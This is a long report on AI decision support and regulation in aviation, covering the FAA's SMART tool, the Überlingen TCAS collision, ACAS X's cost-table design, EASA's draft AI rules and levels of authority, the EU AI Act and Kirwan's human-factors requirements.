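IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, goes further in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). It accepts AI only as decision support, a condition SMART nominally meets. It also wants controllers to help set the requirements for a new tool, define the training before anyone uses it and take part in the risk assessment. Reports of staff learning about SMART days before its launch suggest, if accurate, that the FAA fell short of this. IFATCA warns that designing tools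 around management's goals can reduce the margins people need when something unexpected happens.

IFATCA also expects that a controller who rejects optional advice will in practice be held responsible if an incident follows. A facility manager could face the same pressure. A manager who rejects a good recommendation has to explain the delays alone, but can blame the software and the specialists who forwarded the recommendation after following a bad one. Managers may therefore accept advice they do not trust, and training about automation bias would do little to prevent that.

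### When the tool or its data fail

The FAA's response to a fault in its communications network is an example of a fallback. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, three days after SMART's expansion, the agency had a technical problem and ordered a nationwide ground stop, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. A ground stop keeps departing aircraft at their airports while controllers continue to guide those already in the air. Duffy said the communications problem affected all the en route centres, according to *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026).

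*FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials found no link to AI. They traced the fault to ageing air traffic control equipment, and flights resumed after more than four hours. The FAA also said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Its recommendations reach controllers' sectors only through people.

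The grounding is still a useful example because the FAA could similarly let fewer flights depart if its planning software stopped working, until staff could manage the traffic without it. IFATCA's policy is that controllers must always be able to handle their airspace safely when a tool fails. If their skills have faded through reliance on the tool, the federation wants traffic reduced to a level they can handle without it. Passengers and airlines would bear the disruption, as they did in November.

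For now, if SMART fails, planners can fall back on the older systems it works alongside. That will become harder once FMDS has replaced the old command centre software, because SMART depends on FMDS for its data and a fault in FMDS could affect both. By then, planners may also have had less practice at planning a day's traffic themselves. The lawmakers asked in October how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, and asked again in November what would keep operations going if it failed.

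Degraded data may be more dangerous than an outage. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and a blank screen is an obvious failure. If a weather feed froze at 2 p.m. and SMART kept producing plausible recommendations from the old data, nobody would have reason to order a ground stop until sectors began to overfill. Planners could find the fault sooner by comparing each hour's forecast with the actual traffic and weather, but someone on an already busy shift would have to do it.

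## Automatic collision avoidance and who must be obeyed

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots instructions when people have failed to keep two aircraft apart and a collision may be only half a minute away, whereas SMART's users have hours to question its advice. TCAS follows hand-written rules and does not learn, so few people would now call it AI. But airlines have relied on it since the 1990s, and it forced aviation to settle whether a crew should obey a machine or a person when the two give opposite instructions. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing 71 people, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the air traffic controller.

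### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to an interrogation signal. TCAS sends these signals to nearby aircraft and works out their distance from the time each reply takes to arrive. A directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's height. TCAS doesn't need ground radar, so it keeps working if a control centre's equipment fails.

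TCAS repeats the exchange to measure how fast the distance is shrinking. It divides the distance by that closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. If they are 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots, the estimate is 36 seconds.

The German accident investigators' report on the collision, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives the alert times for aircraft above 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, TCAS issues a traffic advisory if the aircraft also seem likely to pass too close vertically. This spoken "traffic, traffic" prepares the crew. With 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".

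TCAS chooses the direction by comparing a climb with a descent. According to FAA slides, it aims for a vertical distance of 300 to 700 feet between the aircraft. If either direction would achieve that, it picks the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's height. When both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose transmits its choice and the other takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed tie-break makes one of them switch.

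The system assumes that pilots react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If it takes about three seconds to reach that rate, an aircraft climbs or descends roughly 700 feet in 35 seconds. Two aircraft that start at the same height will therefore pass about 1,400 feet apart if both crews obey, and about 700 feet apart if one obeys and the other stays level. If both descend at the same rate, they will have no vertical separation.

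### The collision at Überlingen

The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that part of German airspace. Two controllers were on duty that night. At about 21:15 (times are UTC, two hours behind local time) one of them went to rest in a lounge out of earshot, as controllers there had done on quiet nights for years.

Technicians had just started work on the computers to rearrange the sectors. At 21:13 they switched the radar display to a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert and raised the minimum separation from five nautical miles to seven. At 21:23 they switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system then developed a fault.

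At 21:29:50 a Boeing 757 cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels, with two pilots on board, reached flight level 360, as the remaining controller had instructed. Twenty-one seconds later the crew of a Tupolev 154, flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, reported that they were at the same level. The aircraft were still about 64 nautical miles apart on crossing tracks. One routine instruction would have kept them apart, but the controller did not notice the conflict.

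A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen at the time. The controller had to talk to its crew on another frequency from the next workstation, where the screen showed a different scale. The controller moved between the two desks on a wheeled chair, and also had to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, but seven attempts failed. A conflict alert went off in Karlsruhe at 21:33:24, and controllers there tried 11 times to phone Zurich. The BFU calculated that the last chance to restore separation with an ordinary descent passed at 21:33:49.

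| Time | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic". The copilot has just left the controls to go to the lavatory |
| 21:34:49 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to flight level 350 | The pilot in command orders the descent before the message ends | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the message | Begins to descend as TCAS says "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend". The captain starts down within about two seconds |
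| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction, then reports the Boeing on the wrong side | Acknowledges and continues down | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Is dealing with the Airbus and misses the Boeing's call | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collides with the Boeing at 34,890 feet | Collides with the Tupolev |

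A third pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down." When the second advisory came, the third pilot pointed it out again, and nobody answered.

Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision on its own. The investigators concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the first TCAS advisories would have worked if both crews had followed them. The investigators also thought the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

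TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew went the wrong way, but only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two were descending less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its advice. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, the change would have reversed the Boeing's advisory in time to prevent the collision, provided that the crew obeyed.

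### Technical and organisational causes

The BFU found no relevant technical defect in either aircraft, and both TCAS units worked as designed. The technical failures were on the ground. The visual alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, was off. A separate audible alert sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, too slowly to show the Boeing's descent in time.

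These failures left the controller without help because of how the centre had organised the work. The written notice about the maintenance did not mention that the visual alert would be unavailable, and neither controller had read it. The company's safety unit did not know about the maintenance, so it never assessed the risk. Nobody told the neighbouring centres that the telephones were off. A manager and a system specialist were in the control room and could have helped, but the controller did not know why they were there. The controller also did not know that there was a working mobile phone at the supervisor's desk.

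The investigators judged that the fallback radar was good enough for safe operations, so the systemic causes they listed on the ground were about staffing. Managers had not ensured that controllers continuously staffed all open workstations at night, and had tolerated the long rests. The focus on staffing seems fair, because a second controller could have watched the upper airspace while the first dealt with the Airbus. But the equipment made the staffing problem worse. It did not show that the visual alert was off, so a controller who saw no warning could assume there was no conflict.

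The other systemic cause was that the rules for pilots were unclear and inconsistent. The Tupolev's operations manual called controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Boeing crew had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, but the Tupolev crew had received only classroom instruction and practice in a parked aircraft. Their home country did not require TCAS, so they seldom flew with it.

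### Why crews must now follow the machine

Three months after the collision, the investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to make pilots follow TCAS even if a controller told them otherwise. ICAO revised its procedures accordingly. European rules now require crews to follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. *Appendix 1 to Opinion 03/2024* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), refers to those rules and to ICAO's training guidelines for pilots.

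British controllers learn never to base a decision on tools alone, but pilots must follow TCAS advisories. This is mainly because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time and may not know which advisory the other has received. TCAS also recalculates every second. If one crew ignores its advisory and follows a plan that seems better, the other crew's advisory no longer fits the situation.

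TCAS can be wrong, for instance if a faulty instrument reports the wrong height, but at night pilots have little to check it against. The Tupolev crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height or path. The rule to obey TCAS applies only for the few seconds of an emergency. The rest of the time, crews follow controllers, whose job is to keep aircraft far enough apart that TCAS never has to intervene.

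In 2002 controllers already had a matching rule that they were not to alter an aircraft's path once its crew had reported an advisory. The rule did not help at Überlingen because the Boeing crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, and the controller missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to control centres automatically. Such a link might have stopped the controller from telling the Tupolev to descend a second time, seven seconds after TCAS had told it to climb. It could not have prevented his first order, which came before the advisory.

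EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers the display of these transmissions to controllers. ACAS, short for airborne collision avoidance system, is the general name for this kind of equipment. One problem is that the display shows what the system advised but not whether the crew is following it. Controllers also have to deal with other aircraft that the manoeuvre brings closer. SKYbrary's *ACAS* guidance for controllers, updated in March 2025, says that no set of rules fits every case and leaves much to controllers' judgement.

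Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The investigators recommended having at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with another to handle approaches to Friedrichshafen. They also wanted a clear indication when the conflict alert was unavailable, an audible alarm that continued until someone acknowledged it, and telephones that rerouted calls automatically.

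It is harder to establish how often crews obey than what the rule requires. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool* (2025) is for assessing individual responses, and its user guide gives no overall compliance rate. A single rate would hide the important difference between reacting late and going the wrong way. A pilot who takes 15 seconds to react instead of five still moves about 460 feet before the closest approach, but one who goes the wrong way can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre.

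### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS's designers wrote rules for when to alert and which way to send each aircraft. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and their partners instead specified how bad each outcome would be and had a computer work out the best advice for every situation in advance. The aircraft carries the results in a table and looks up advice there about once a second.

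Each situation in the table, called a state, includes the vertical distance between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time to closest approach and any advisory already in force. The actions are the advisories the system can give, including no advisory. A near mid-air collision, which usually means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large penalty. Alerting a crew or changing the advice carries a small one, which discourages needless alerts and reversals.

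The computer starts at the closest approach, where it knows the cost of each state, and works backwards one step at a time. With *k* steps left, the expected cost of action *a* in state *s* is:

*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*)

*C* is the immediate cost of the action. *P* is the probability that the action leads to state *s′* at the next step, and the sum covers all possible next states. *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) is the expected cost from that state onwards if the system always chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The smallest *Q*ₖ for a state becomes its *J*ₖ, which the computer uses to calculate the values for the step before.

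A simple invented example has two states, "close" and "apart", and two actions, waiting and advising a climb. The penalty is 1,000 if the aircraft end up close and zero if they end up apart, plus 20 for each step with an advisory. From "close", the aircraft stay close with probability 0.7 after waiting and 0.2 after advising a climb. From "apart", waiting brings them close with probability 0.01, and advising a climb always keeps them apart.

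With one step left, waiting in the close state costs 0.7 × 1,000 = 700, and climbing costs 20 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 220. The cost of being close is the lower of the two, 220. When the aircraft are apart, waiting is better and costs 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. With two steps left, climbing from the close state therefore costs 20 + 0.2 × 220 + 0.8 × 10 = 72.

| Steps left | Close: wait | Close: climb | Better choice when close | Apart: wait |
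|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 220 | Climb | 10 |
| 2 | 157 | 72 | Climb | 12 |
| 3 | 54 | 44 | Climb | 13 |
| 4 | 35 | 39 | Wait | 13 |

With four steps left, waiting has the lower expected penalty even though the aircraft are close. They may move apart without help, and there is still time to advise a climb if they don't. TCAS uses a fixed alert time for each range of heights, but here the calculation determines when to alert. The timing also depends on the penalties people choose. If the penalty for an advisory were 50 instead of 20, the table would recommend waiting with three steps left as well. Engineers can calculate which advice has the lowest expected penalty, but someone has to decide how many needless alerts to accept to prevent one collision.

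The real table has far more states, and measurement errors always leave some doubt about which one the aircraft is in. ACAS X therefore weighs the costs across the states that fit the measurements. Pilots still hear familiar instructions such as "climb", and the system still coordinates with a TCAS unit in the other aircraft.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* reports tests of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in the same kind of safety simulation that evaluators had used for TCAS. Compared with the latest TCAS, version 7.1, ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent and give fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. The aircraft and pilots were simulated, so the benefit in service depends partly on whether real crews respond as the simulated pilots did.

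A February 2025 rule made ACAS Xa legal equipment in Europe. The European Union (2025) now accepts either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1 on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. Airlines can keep their existing TCAS units, so the rule does not show how many airliners carry ACAS Xa in 2026. European authorities had not approved the later versions, such as those for drones, when EUROCONTROL published its guide in April 2025.

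### Downer's argument about long experience

According to the sociologist John Downer, airliners are reliable because they fly for a very large number of hours and their designs change little, a policy he calls "innovative restraint" (summarised in Hayes and Skogstad, 2025, *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*). Industry authors more often credit certification, compliance with rules and backup systems.

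Arithmetic supports Downer. A common certification target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is no more than one in a billion flight hours. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a design meets this target, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Katz (2025) charts the world's annual jet flight hours on a scale that ends at 80 million. Even at that rate, with every jet using the same design, three billion hours would take more than 37 years. Engineers can make a case for a new design sooner only because most of it resembles designs that have already flown for a long time.

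TCAS has changed in the slow way he describes. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic for cases where both aircraft climb or descend together, as they did at Überlingen. It also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", which the FAA describes as a clearer way to tell pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent. According to SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, this version became mandatory in Europe in December 2015 and in ICAO's worldwide standard in January 2017. Many aircraft, notably in the United States, still used older versions.

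But that also meant European airlines could keep using the old reversal logic for 13 years after the collision, even though engineers had a correction before it happened. A stable design gives people time to find its faults, but passengers remain exposed to those faults while the industry agrees on a fix and installs it.

Zurich's night shifts are a stronger counterexample. Managers' years of experience with one controller working alone mostly showed that one person could handle a quiet night when the equipment worked, although it seemed to show that the practice was safe. They had a warning in May 2001, when two aircraft came too close while the same controller was working alone. The investigators attributed part of the problem to the lack of a second controller, but the company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens.

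I think Downer's argument holds if experience covers the whole arrangement, including the crews' training and the staffing on the ground, and if somebody studies the near misses. By 2002 the industry had used TCAS for years, but the Tupolev's pilot in command, who had to decide whether to obey it, had made only four foreign flights with it that year.

### What this means for AI that is often updated

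Frequent updates would remove the stability that Downer's argument depends on. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed 10 experts in aviation safety or AI, one of whom described manufacturers who spend five years developing and testing a component and then avoid changing it. The same expert worried that new versions of AI software would arrive before anyone had time to assess the last one in service. Another said that each round of training could create new hazards.

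If every jet in the world used an AI system that its developer changed once a month, each version would fly for only about 6.7 million hours, based on 80 million flight hours a year. Flying that long without a serious failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures occurred less than once in 2.2 million hours. The target is about 450 times stricter. Experience with earlier versions would count only for behaviour that retraining had left unchanged, which is one reason approving machine learning is a problem for Europe's draft rules for AI in aviation.

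ACAS X avoids part of this problem because its table is fixed once regulators have approved it. Engineers can change a penalty and compute a new table, but the change may affect advice in situations they did not have in mind, so they have to test the whole new table. Hayes and Skogstad report a similar restriction on AI aboard aircraft in general. The software may collect data in flight, but developers can use that data to change the software only through further development and recertification.

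Supporters of faster change can reply that simulation makes up for some of the missing experience. Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary flying, but a simulator can be set to produce only those. In one test of TCAS, the FAA's technical centre simulated about 8.4 million encounters between pairs of aircraft, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed the results. If an aircraft had one such encounter in every 1,000 flight hours (an invented rate), 8.4 million encounters would take 8.4 billion hours of flying. The test included manoeuvres somewhat beyond the usual range, so its results are better for finding weaknesses than for predicting an accident rate. The laboratory ran a separate analysis with encounters modelled on American airspace.

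This is a good reply for faults in the software's logic, but a weaker one for faults in how people use the software, because a simulation contains only the behaviour its designers put into it. If every simulated pilot had obeyed TCAS, the simulation would not have reproduced the Überlingen accident, however many encounters it ran. Designers can now include pilots who react late or follow a controller instead, but they know to do so partly because of that accident. One of the experts interviewed by Hayes and Skogstad made the related point that people in an emergency may notice things that no sensor records.

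Introducing software in stages can fill some of that gap. A developer could first run a new version in a shadow trial, like the one planned for Project Bluebird's agent, and compare its advice with the approved version's on ordinary flights. Crews would not hear the new advice, so the trial would not show how they respond to it. To learn that, a few airlines would have to use the new version first and report every advisory, including those that ended safely. The developer would also have to leave the software unchanged long enough for the reports to apply to the version other airlines would get.

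## Europe's draft rules for AI in aviation

In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed draft rules that would keep AI software in aviation unchanged between approved updates. Safety-related systems could not keep learning while in use, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would retrain them offline and take each new version through a documented change process. The proposal also covers how developers can show that software trained on data is safe, and what the people who work with it must be able to do. None of it was binding by early December 2026.

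### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article on oversight requires developers to design a system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system if necessary.

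Aviation already has its own safety law and inspectors, so EU lawmakers chose to bring these requirements in through that law. *Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) obliges the European Commission to take them "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. A company selling such a system to a control centre would therefore answer to aviation inspectors. The wording lets the Commission adapt the requirements, so their final form depends largely on what EASA drafts.

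Lawmakers revised this arrangement in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 108 had required the Commission to consider the AI requirements when writing rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus extends this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on aircrew, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, notes that lawmakers called it a "technical correction". The change still matters for controllers because the duty now covers rules on their licences and training, as well as on their equipment.

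The Omnibus also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements had been due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. Aviation law is in Section B, so neither date is a deadline for a control centre. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission rather than developers. Developers will get a deadline only when the Commission adopts new aviation rules.

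The Omnibus also changes the meaning of "safety component". Under it, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or service efficiency do not have one. Software that warns of conflicts clearly has a safety function, but software that recommends shortcuts to save fuel is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that it only optimises performance, even though a bad shortcut can put one aircraft in the path of another. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) ties the amount of evidence needed to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. A supplier would find it harder to avoid that test by describing the product differently.

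### What EASA has proposed so far

EASA split its rulemaking into two proposals. The first, NPA 2025-07 (a notice of proposed amendment), came out on 10 November 2025 and contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that learn from data and assist people or cooperate with them. The group that helped write it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the simulator company CAE, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

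The second proposal is supposed to connect these general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing among those affected. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. The second proposal had not appeared by then and does not seem to have appeared since. Control centres can therefore read the general specifications but not the rules that would apply them to their own work.

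EASA also publishes concept papers, guidance that developers can use to prepare for approval before binding rules exist. The second issue, from March 2024, covers machine learning at the two lower levels of authority. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue that adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still offered only the proposed version.

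The wider scope matters for air traffic control because many of its most advanced systems fell outside the 2024 guidance. EUROCONTROL's ARGOS, for example, solves conflicts with hand-written rules. Britain is no longer a member of EASA, but British agents would also have fallen outside the guidance, since Hawk follows a decision tree and some newer ones use reinforcement learning. A controller supervising these systems has much the same job whatever method the software uses.

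### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI into four main levels, from 0 to 3, by its relationship with the person who uses it. Levels 1 to 3 each have two parts. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Tidies stored radar recordings overnight |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Predicts how fast an aircraft will climb |
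| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends a clearance |
| 2A | Carries out tasks towards a goal the person has set | Resolves a conflict that the controller has assigned to it |
| 2B | Takes initiative and negotiates with the person | Finds a conflict, starts to resolve it and changes its plan if the controller objects |
| 3A | Runs the operation, but a person can override it | Controls a quiet sector while someone monitors several |
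| 3B | Runs the operation, and nobody can override it | Controls a sector alone |

Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL considers the step from 2A to 2B the critical one, because a system that takes initiative is unlike anything in today's airline cockpits. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025), part of the difference is that software at 2A helps a person reach their own goal, while at 2B control becomes shared.

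Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. The technology could be ready much sooner. Regulators could then use the wait to collect evidence about supervision, but only if somebody runs the trials.

A system's level describes its formal authority, which may differ from its influence. If a Level 1B tool recommends 200 clearances in a shift and the controller accepts 199 after a glance, the tool is making most of the decisions, even though the controller speaks every instruction. EASA therefore has good reason to consider controllers' reliance on a tool as well as its level. A provider could measure reliance by inserting a few bad recommendations in a simulator and counting how many its controllers accept.

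### Evidence for software that learns

Engineers normally certify aviation software by starting with written requirements, tracing each one through the design to the code, and testing that the code meets it. This does not work well for a trained model, whose behaviour comes from its data. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which the German Aerospace Center's 2025 paper *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* treats as the counterpart of development assurance for ordinary software. Developers have to justify their choice of data and their training process, and show that the model performs well on cases it has not seen.

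They must also define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed and approved to work, and show that their data represent it. An overall success rate is not enough. Suppose a developer tests a conflict adviser on 100,000 recorded encounters, and 99.9 per cent of its recommendations are safe. If only 200 of the encounters took place near thunderstorms, and they produced 20 of the 100 unsafe recommendations, the tool fails once in 1,000 encounters overall but once in 10 near storms.

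After correcting the model, the developer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that it now fails in fewer than one in 1,000 storm encounters. That takes about 3,000 new storm encounters without an unsafe recommendation. If storm encounters make up 0.2 per cent of traffic, as in the first test, the developer would have to search about 1.5 million recorded encounters to find them. Simulating storms would be quicker, but the developer would have to show that the simulated storms resemble real ones.

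The developer could instead exclude storms from the operational design domain, but this would create new problems for the control centre. Someone would have to decide when a storm is close enough to switch off the tool, and controllers would then lose its help just as traffic becomes harder to manage. If they have come to depend on it, the centre may have to reduce traffic before every storm. The exclusion can also affect staffing and training for years.

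EASA separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those a user needs during operations, and says the level of detail should suit the situation. This fits the interviews in which controllers wanted explanations mostly for work done after the aircraft were safe. The distinction also means a good log for investigators would not make up for a display that a controller has no time to read.

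The ethics part of the framework covers some issues that arise in daily work. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides on the agency's plans, lists gaps in competence and the risk of deskilling alongside personal data, unfair bias and environmental impact. EASA has moved overreliance from this part to human factors. There is a case for moving deskilling too, because it affects whether a controller can take over.

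After approval, organisations would have to monitor the system against measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. A centre using a conflict adviser could track how often controllers change its advice, and how close aircraft would have come without those changes. It would learn more slowly from counting how often aircraft come too close, because such events are so rare that the count could stay at zero for months while the advice got worse.

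### A conflict adviser at Level 1 and Level 2

An AI that advises controllers on conflicts between aircraft is a useful example because the air navigation provider, the organisation that runs the control centre, could start with recommendations and later let the software issue clearances. EASA has left the detailed rules for control centres to its second proposal, so the table applies EASA's general themes to an invented adviser. It lists separately what the developer and the provider would have to show.

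| Who must show what | Level 1: recommends clearances | Level 2: also issues some clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: performance | Its recommendations are safe in the traffic and weather it covers | Its clearances stay safe if a pilot responds late or misunderstands |
| Developer: display | Controllers can see the assumptions that matter in time to use them | Controllers can also see what it has sent, what comes next and how to stop it |
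| Developer: failure | It makes missing data and unfamiliar traffic obvious | It also leaves aircraft safely separated while a controller takes over |
| Provider: controller's role | Busy controllers notice and reject bad recommendations | Busy controllers notice bad clearances and can take over the whole sector |
| Provider: training and staffing | Controllers know its weak spots and can work without it | Controllers practise regularly without it, and enough of them are on duty if it fails |
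| Provider: monitoring | Records show which recommendations controllers accepted, changed or rejected | Records also show when controllers intervened and how long they took |

Neither organisation can produce all this evidence alone. The developer knows what is in the training data but lacks the provider's knowledge of its rosters and sectors, and the provider may have no way to inspect the model. An examination such as Machine Basic Training, which grades an agent in isolation, would supply part of the developer's evidence at Level 2 and almost none of the provider's.

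The developer's evidence also has to match the provider's. Suppose the developer assumes that a controller can take over within 30 seconds, but the provider's simulator trials show that some controllers need 90. Each organisation's file could be complete, and it would still be unsafe for those controllers to use the software. The software would have to give an earlier warning or keep aircraft safe for longer, or the provider would have to limit the traffic. Someone at the regulator needs to read both files together to find the mismatch.

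The move to Level 2 changes the provider's task more than the developer's. The provider has to replace the practice that controllers lose when they no longer give every clearance. It also has to show that a controller who did not choose the last 20 clearances can understand the traffic well enough to give the next one.

The AI Act's training requirement has become weaker. Mitchell pointed out that the Act required staff to have enough AI literacy, but the Omnibus has reduced this to a duty to take measures that support it. A short general course might satisfy that duty without covering where a controller's particular AI adviser fails. The aviation rules will have to provide that detail.

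### Kirwan's 165 requirements

Kirwan drew on seven decades of human factors research to write a much longer list for designers, with 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The list came from HAIKU, an EU-funded project on future AI assistants in aviation. It is broader than EASA's framework because it also covers organisational practices and staff well-being, which can affect whether people accept a system and whether they catch its errors.

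Such a list is written in advance because aviation may not have time to learn from experience. Existing human factors rules developed over decades of operations and accidents. AI could bring a change as large as the arrival of cockpits with computer screens. Kirwan recalls that this last radical change was followed at first by a series of "automation-assisted accidents".

Kirwan applied the requirements to three HAIKU prototypes:

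- A cockpit assistant helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. It directs the pilot to the instruments that matter, while the pilot stays in charge.
- Another cockpit assistant helps a crew choose a new destination when weather or a closure rules out the planned one. It weighs factors such as fuel, runway length and passengers' connections, and the crew can negotiate with it.
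- A digital assistant for a remote control tower, where controllers watch an airport through cameras, takes over repetitive tasks. It can carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

Kirwan concluded that the requirements worked for designs at different stages and with different degrees of autonomy, and that the design teams found the approach acceptable. The test was whether the list gave the teams new insights and led to convincing improvements. That is a sensible first test for a design aid, but it does not show that pilots or controllers make fewer mistakes with the improved versions. The prototypes also came from the same project as the list. In a stronger test, one team would use the list and another only EASA's guidance, and researchers would compare how many deliberately planted faults people catch with each design.

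A broader list of requirements could cover problems with the tower assistant that lie outside its software. The veto would be of little use if the tower's managers had cut staff because of the assistant or criticised controllers whose vetoes caused delays, even if the button were large, clear and quick and the design met every requirement about the screen. A regulator that inspected only the software would find neither problem, so a requirement on organisational readiness would also have to give inspectors access to rosters and managers.

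Kirwan's paper is less reliable on the law. It states that the AI Act rules out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for safety-critical systems because they make things up. The Act has no such ban, but a model that makes things up would have trouble meeting its requirements for accuracy and robustness. EASA discussed research on these models at its September conference.

### One pilot in cruise and the 737 MAX

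EASA has already judged one proposal to reduce people's role in the cockpit. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Under the proposal, known as extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested, so airlines could use smaller crews.

A 2025 study for EASA concluded that there was not enough evidence that having one pilot at the controls while the other rests would be as safe as having two, at least in today's cockpits. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and would have nobody to catch a mistake. The resting pilot would need time to become fully alert after waking. An assistant like HAIKU's could help a startled pilot focus, but a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot follow its directions.

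The study found that supporters of flights with one pilot in cruise could not demonstrate that these flights would be equally safe. It did not show that they would crash more often, but EASA's approach puts the burden of proof on supporters. The agency takes the same position on AI, which it says "cannot lower safety expectations". For a Level 2 conflict agent, a provider would therefore need positive evidence that a supervising controller can do what a working controller does now, and a short trial without accidents would not be enough.

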